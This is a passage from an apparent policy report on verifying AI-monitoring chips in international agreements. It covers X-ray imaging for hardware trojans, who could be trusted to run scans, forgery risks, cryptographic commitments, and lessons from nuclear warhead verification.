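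Huang's method is also meant for people who distrust the manufacturer and want to check their own devices. A verification chip would instead sit in the data centre of the state it monitors, and an exposed back would make it easier for that state to attack the chip with a laser. Opaque epoxy would prevent this but would also block the infrared camera, so the parties would have to photograph the chip before sealing it and break the seal for any later inspection.

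### Combining the methods

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that laboratories usually reserve their strongest methods for small samples, high-risk batches and parts already under suspicion. The same approach would suit an agreement. Inspectors could photograph every chip in infrared and measure its power use, then fully image a few hundred, including all that looked unusual.

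The full images would make cheap power and infrared tests more useful. Inspectors could record each sampled chip's power use and infrared image before scanning or delayering it. If the scan found nothing wrong, these records would serve as the "golden" reference that buyers normally lack. However, a reference chip could still contain changes that the scan can't detect, such as altered doping.

Low-resolution X-ray imaging would be an option between infrared imaging and a full scan. The commercial microscopes that Fonseca and colleagues list have resolutions from 1 µm, which is little better than infrared, to 300 nm, which is several times sharper. They also show the upper metal layers, which the lower ones hide from the infrared camera. At 500 nm, the minimum dose is about a thousandth of the dose that damaged the transistor at the 22 nm node. But a three-dimensional scan of every chip would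 be slow. At the speed of Batey and colleagues' fastest synchrotron scan, even a single flat view of a 4 mm² die at 285 nm would take about four hours. The layers would overlap in that view, though software could compare it with one calculated from the layout file.

If inspectors photographed every chip and fully imaged a sample, the photographs could reveal a large block of extra circuitry in any chip. The sample would probably reveal a small change made to many chips, if full imaging can detect it. An attacker could still make a small change to a handful of chips, and how much damage that could do depends on whether the agreement relies on any single chip.

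## Who could be trusted to run the imaging?

Two rival states would struggle to agree on a single laboratory to image their verification chips, and there is no sign that anyone has tried to set one up. The state that relies on a chip has to be sure that the images are genuine, while the state that supplied it has to be sure that they won't reveal its design to a competitor. Publishing the design would remove most of this conflict, because each state could then image a sample of the chips in its own laboratory.

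### What each side has to lose

If one state supplies the chips and another inspects them, the inspecting state has to worry that the laboratory might side with the supplier and forge the results. The laboratory could swap in a clean chip before the scan, or skip the scan and calculate the diffraction patterns that a clean chip would have produced. This calculation takes little computing compared with reconstructing an image. A reconstruction program calculates every pattern once per iteration, so 1,000 iterations take about a thousand times as much work as calculating each pattern once for a forgery.

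Forgery can hurt the supplying state too, because a hostile inspector could invent a trojan and use it as a pretext for leaving the agreement. But the supplier's main worry is theft. Levi said in the USC Viterbi article that with this technology, "hiding intellectual property in a chip is over". Imaging could expose the foundry's secrets as well as the designer's. Levi and Aeppli found that samples from different companies were as distinct as fingerprints and revealed much about how each company makes its chips.

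Levi's remark goes too far. Nobody seems to have recovered a complete netlist from X-ray images, and a competitor who can buy a chip has always been able to delayer it. But X-ray imaging would make copying harder to detect. Delayering destroys the chip, so a supplier who counts the returned chips knows how many are missing. A laboratory with an X-ray beam could return every chip and keep a copy of the design. Baker and colleagues point out that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design data for leading AI chips, which would make disclosure less harmful, but this doesn't help a company with a new design that nobody has stolen yet.

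The laboratory could also replace the chip, cut a wire through the thinned silicon with an ion beam, or leave the X-ray beam on one spot for too long. A normal fine scan already delivers a potentially damaging dose, so the excess might go unnoticed until the chip failed in service. The parties can avoid these risks by never putting a scanned chip back into use. If they check a sample, they lose only a few hundred chips. They should also scan the chips before loading any secret keys, since the contents of some kinds of memory are visible in an image.

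### Where the synchrotrons are

Levi and Aeppli wrote in 2022 that the Swiss Light Source was one of the 15 brightest sources of coherent X-rays built so far. These are some of the facilities that can image chips or could probably adapt a beamline to do so:

| Country | Facility | Who runs it | Related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Swiss Light Source, Villigen | Paul Scherrer Institute, a federal research institute | Chip scans of 2017, 2019 and 2024 |
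| United States | Advanced Photon Source, near Chicago | Argonne National Laboratory, for the Department of Energy | Scan of a 16 nm chip |
| Germany | PETRA III, Hamburg | DESY, a national research centre | Microcontroller scan of 2026 |
| Sweden | MAX IV, Lund | Lund University | Ptychographic tomography |
| United Kingdom | Diamond Light Source, Oxfordshire | A company owned by the government and the Wellcome Trust | High-speed ptychography |
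| France | ESRF, Grenoble | An organisation funded by a group of mostly European countries | Ptychography |
| Japan | NanoTerasu, Sendai | A national research institute with regional and industrial partners | Scans of etched holes for flash memory |
| China | HEPS, Beijing | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Test chart at a resolution below 8 nm |
| Brazil | Sirius, Campinas | CNPEM, a national research centre | Coherent X-ray imaging |

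South Korea and Taiwan, where companies make many of the world's advanced chips, also have synchrotrons. The nine countries in the table include the United States and five of its military allies. The United States and China could each do the imaging at home, although the Chinese result in the table comes from a flat test chart, not a chip.

A state without a suitable ring could buy beam time abroad and send its own scientists, but it would still depend on the host's beam, detector and staff. Building a ring takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The laboratory instrument at NIST has so far imaged only wires 160 nm wide. Delayering is therefore the realistic way for most states to check chips independently, since laboratories almost everywhere can buy an electron microscope.

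### How rivals could share the work

The arrangement that requires the least trust is for each state to draw its own random sample from the same batch and image it at home. No rival can then forge the images. But the state also gets a complete copy of the design, and its findings convince nobody else, because the supplier can dismiss images of a trojan as fake. To help settle such a dispute, the parties could keep some sealed chips from the same batch under joint guard. If the factory altered a mask, the sealed chips should show the same change, but if it altered only a few chips, the sealed ones will probably be clean and the dispute will continue.

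The supplier could instead run the scans itself while inspectors watch. The United Kingdom and Norway divided the work this way in a 2010 exercise on nuclear disarmament. According to slides by the UK government (2012), the host supplied and operated the equipment to protect its security, and in return agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. Having the supplier run the scans would protect a chip's design well, but the inspectors would mostly be watching the supplier's computers, which the supplier could program to display false results.

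The parties could also send the chips to a neutral laboratory. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification authorities, along with ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets, but nobody has yet set one up for chips. Switzerland looks like the natural host because it has the most experience, but neutrality is hard to prove. Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, secretly belonged to American and West German intelligence agencies for years. The 2020 chip-scanning paper by Holler and colleagues carries a notice giving the US government the right to distribute it, usually a sign that the government helped pay for the research. A Chinese negotiator would bring this up, even though it doesn't make the Swiss group partial. A laboratory that held the designs of several states would also be a target for intelligence services, however honest its staff.

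In a joint facility, both sides would guard the building and watch each other. Iran and Israel are both members of SESAME, a synchrotron in Jordan, so hostile states can at least own such a machine together, although scientists use SESAME for open research. For the computers, the parties could borrow an arrangement that Baker and colleagues propose for analysing AI workloads, in which the inspecting side supplies and operates the machines in an inner room. The other side controls the space around that room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave.

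The microscope is harder to share than the computers because its detector and motion controllers contain chips of their own. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, treats any information-processing chip that a state didn't make at home as untrusted, even after inspection. Each side could bring its own detector, and a coin toss could decide which one records which part of the scan. If one detector invented data, its patterns would conflict with the other's. But an alteration in a part of the scan that only one detector recorded might still go undetected.

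Finally, rivals could scan the same chip one after another, which delayering doesn't allow. This makes forgery risky because the next scan may contradict it. If the first laboratory reports a clean chip and the second finds an extra wire, the first may have lied or missed the wire, the second may be lying, or someone may have swapped the chip between scans. A third scan can show whether the wire is there now, but not whether the chip is the original one.

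The images might also show whether both scans are of the same chip. Copper wires have slightly rough edges, and much of this roughness varies at random from chip to chip. Two sufficiently fine scans of the same spot on the same chip should show the same bumps, but nobody appears to have tested this as a way to identify a chip. If the rivals take turns scanning, both also get the design, and the chip absorbs the dose of every scan.

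### Committing to the raw data

A cryptographic hash makes it harder to change results after the fact. It is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same one. A party can therefore publish

commitment = hash(file + secret random number)

and reveal the file and the random number later. The random number prevents others from guessing the contents and checking their guess. For a chip scan, the steps could be:

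1. The designer publishes a commitment to the layout file.
2. Both sides choose the chips at random. Each commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides which chips to scan. Neither side can control the sum.
3. The laboratory scans the chips and publishes a commitment to each diffraction pattern as it arrives.
4. The designer reveals the layout, and the laboratory releases the patterns.
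5. Each side checks the commitments, reconstructs the volume with its own software and compares it with the layout.

The commitments take up little space. At 32 bytes each, one for each of the 1.4 million patterns in the fine Swiss scan of 2019 would fill about 45 megabytes in total.

This proposal combines parts that exist elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues specify a similar coin-flip protocol for their data-centre device, and Cankaya's working draft relies on the same order of events, recording a hash of everything first and demanding random pieces of the data later. Rivals may also distrust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a warhead-tracking prototype that combines two hash functions, so that neither side has to rely on the other's. The prototype includes a Russian standard, and its developers tested it in simulation.

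These steps prevent the laboratory from adjusting its data to fit the layout, and the designer from doing the reverse. But a commitment shows only that a file hasn't changed since the commitment was made, not that the data came from the chip. If the supplier secretly gave the laboratory the layout beforehand, the laboratory could commit to forged patterns. It could also reuse data from a clean chip of the same type. Publishing the design solves the secrecy problem but makes forging patterns from the layout easier, which is another reason for each state to do its own scans.

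Inspectors can prevent the reuse of old data by adding a random pattern of platinum dots to the chip just before the scan, as the Swiss team did with its cross. Old data wouldn't contain the dots. But a forger who calculates the diffraction patterns could include the dots, so observers still have to watch the chip, the beam and the cable from the detector.

Independent reconstruction catches a different kind of fraud. If both sides hold the raw data, neither can doctor the finished image, and software that fills in expected patterns is likely to give a different result from software that doesn't. Independent reconstruction can't correct false data, and both programs will miss whatever lies in the missing cone. Results can also differ when nobody has cheated, as the two reconstructions of the microcontroller did, so the parties have to agree in advance how large a difference counts as a finding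 and what happens next. Cankaya notes that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether it came from cheating, a bug or a random fault. If a cheater can always blame a malfunction, the threat of detection is a much weaker deterrent.

### Test chips and second scans

Inspectors can also test the laboratory by adding altered chips to the queue without telling the operators. An operator who reports every chip as clean will fail on the first altered one. If inspectors plant ten altered chips, an operator who hides half of the alterations at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reporting them all. The test also measures honest mistakes, which would give the parties the error rates that the published X-ray work lacks.

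Testing a laboratory by planting altered chips works less well when the operator knows what to hide. If the supplier has told the laboratory exactly where the real trojan is, the laboratory can report every other alteration and pass the test. The planted chips are also difficult to make. Editing a finished chip with an ion beam leaves marks that an operator could recognise, and if the foundry prints the altered chips, it knows which ones they are. Nobody seems to have tried such a test with X-ray ptychography.

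A second scan at another facility is the most direct check on forged data, and it doesn't have to cover the whole chip. At the speed of the fine scan in 2019, ten circles 40 µm across would take 25 days. If the first laboratory had calculated all its patterns from the layout, scanning even one circle might expose the forgery, because the real chip has random roughness that the forger couldn't know. But a laboratory that scanned the chip honestly and forged only the data for the spot with the trojan would almost certainly pass, unless the second laboratory happened to scan that spot.

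### What nuclear arms control has tried

Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner doesn't want them to learn how it works. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that past agreements between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem by verifying the destruction of missiles and bombers instead.

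One of those treaties did allow imaging. Under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at former missile plants could weigh and scan departing vehicles but couldn't enter the vehicles or the plants, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. Inspectors could use the scan to answer a coarse question while learning little else. A coarse X-ray scan could likewise show whether a package contains an extra die without revealing the circuit. But a trojan may be as small as the finest secret details of the design, so a scan sharp enough to find it will also reveal those details.

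An **information barrier** is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only the result, such as "match" or "no match". For a chip, it would reconstruct the volume and compare it with the layout without showing either to anyone. Both sides then have to trust the barrier. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* requires both parties to approve such equipment as unable to acquire sensitive information or do anything beyond its agreed tasks. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) still describes authenticating the equipment as an open problem, despite field exercises in 2020 and 2022.

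The barrier's own chips are a large part of the difficulty. Kowitt and colleagues say they probably contain millions of components at a scale of about 50 nm, far below what X-ray imaging can resolve. X-ray imaging did reach a resolution of 18.9 nm on an intact chip in 2019, but their judgement is fair for checking whole chips. They avoided digital chips by building a neutron counter from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them handle the sensitive signal. In a test at a US national laboratory, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead, from plates of depleted uranium. The team acknowledges that someone could still tamper with a part, and that it hasn't defined a procedure for certifying the device.

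Kütt and Glaser chose an old processor, the 6502, for the same reason. It has only about 4,200 transistors and was designed when nobody expected it to be used for sensitive measurements. At one minute per transistor, an analyst could examine them all in 70 hours. Neither device could run the imaging, because reconstructing a chip takes far too much computing. But the idea works well for the verification chip itself. If a very simple or very old chip can handle a task such as signing reports, inspectors can check it without a synchrotron or a secret-keeping computer.

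In template verification, inspectors compare each warhead with a "golden copy" that they already believe to be genuine. They might take the copy from a deployed weapon chosen at random, since a state is unlikely to base its defence on a fake. Chips suit this method in one respect, because they are cheap enough that inspectors can delayer the reference chip and check it thoroughly. But a chip already in use may still have a backdoor, since a supplier could safely run such chips in its own data centres if only the supplier knew how to open the backdoor. If every chip has the same trojan, they will all match the template.

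**Zero-knowledge comparison.** Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, compared objects without ever recording what they looked like. Their detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Before the inspection, the owner gives each detector enough neutrons to produce Nmax − Nref bubbles, where Nref is the number that a genuine object would add. The inspectors then expose it to neutrons that have passed through the object under test, which adds Nobject:

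total = Nmax − Nref + Nobject

If the object is genuine, every detector ends up with about Nmax bubbles, as it would with nothing in the beam. The inspectors learn only that the object matches. They choose at random which prepared detectors to use with which object, so an owner can't reliably pair a fake with detectors that would hide it. With ten objects and a test that misses 10% of mismatches, a cheating owner has at most a 19% chance of going undetected in one round, and further rounds reduce that chance.

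The team tested this on blocks of aluminium and steel and could tell one matching arrangement from four fakes. When an object fails, the leftover pattern leaks some information about the difference. The method also faces a practical obstacle with chips. Two genuine chips from the same mask differ in roughness at the scale of the scan, so the totals would never be quite flat.

The more serious problem is that matching a chip to a reference doesn't show that the reference is free of backdoors. To rule them out, an inspector would need to see the details that the designer wants to hide. Warhead inspectors don't have this problem because they only need to know that two objects are the same, not how either works.

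Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation. A laboratory could in principle prove that its committed data match a committed layout without revealing either. The 2025 warhead-tracking prototype uses such proofs for short records, but proving a calculation usually takes many thousands of times as much computing as doing it. Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the layout is harmless or that the data came from the chip.

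### Secret designs and published ones

The parties can avoid most of these difficulties by making the chip's design public. For devices that monitor AI chips, Baker and colleagues suggest a design that is as simple as possible, open to everyone and the same for all parties, who might even develop it together. Reviewers from every state can then check the design files for backdoors, and each state can image or delayer its own sample. The images would still reveal the foundry's methods, but those of an older process node have little commercial value.

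An AI accelerator's owner won't publish the design, so reviewers might instead study the files in a room that the supplier controls. They could accept constant escorts, as Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have long done. But they would still remember what they had seen, and an accelerator would take much longer to review than a small security chip. Scanning only the chip's security module and its connections would expose less of the design.

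Cankaya recommends that each side check the evidence on its own hardware, instead of trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. No result would leave the facility unless the two sides' machines agreed. The only parts both sides would have to inspect are simple optical ones, such as the glass splitters that copy a signal to both of them. The design is untested, and it requires each state to have at least one small chip that it trusts. X-ray imaging could help there without any of the conflicts above, because a state that designs its own chip and has a foundry make it can check the chip in its own laboratory and doesn't have to convince anyone else.
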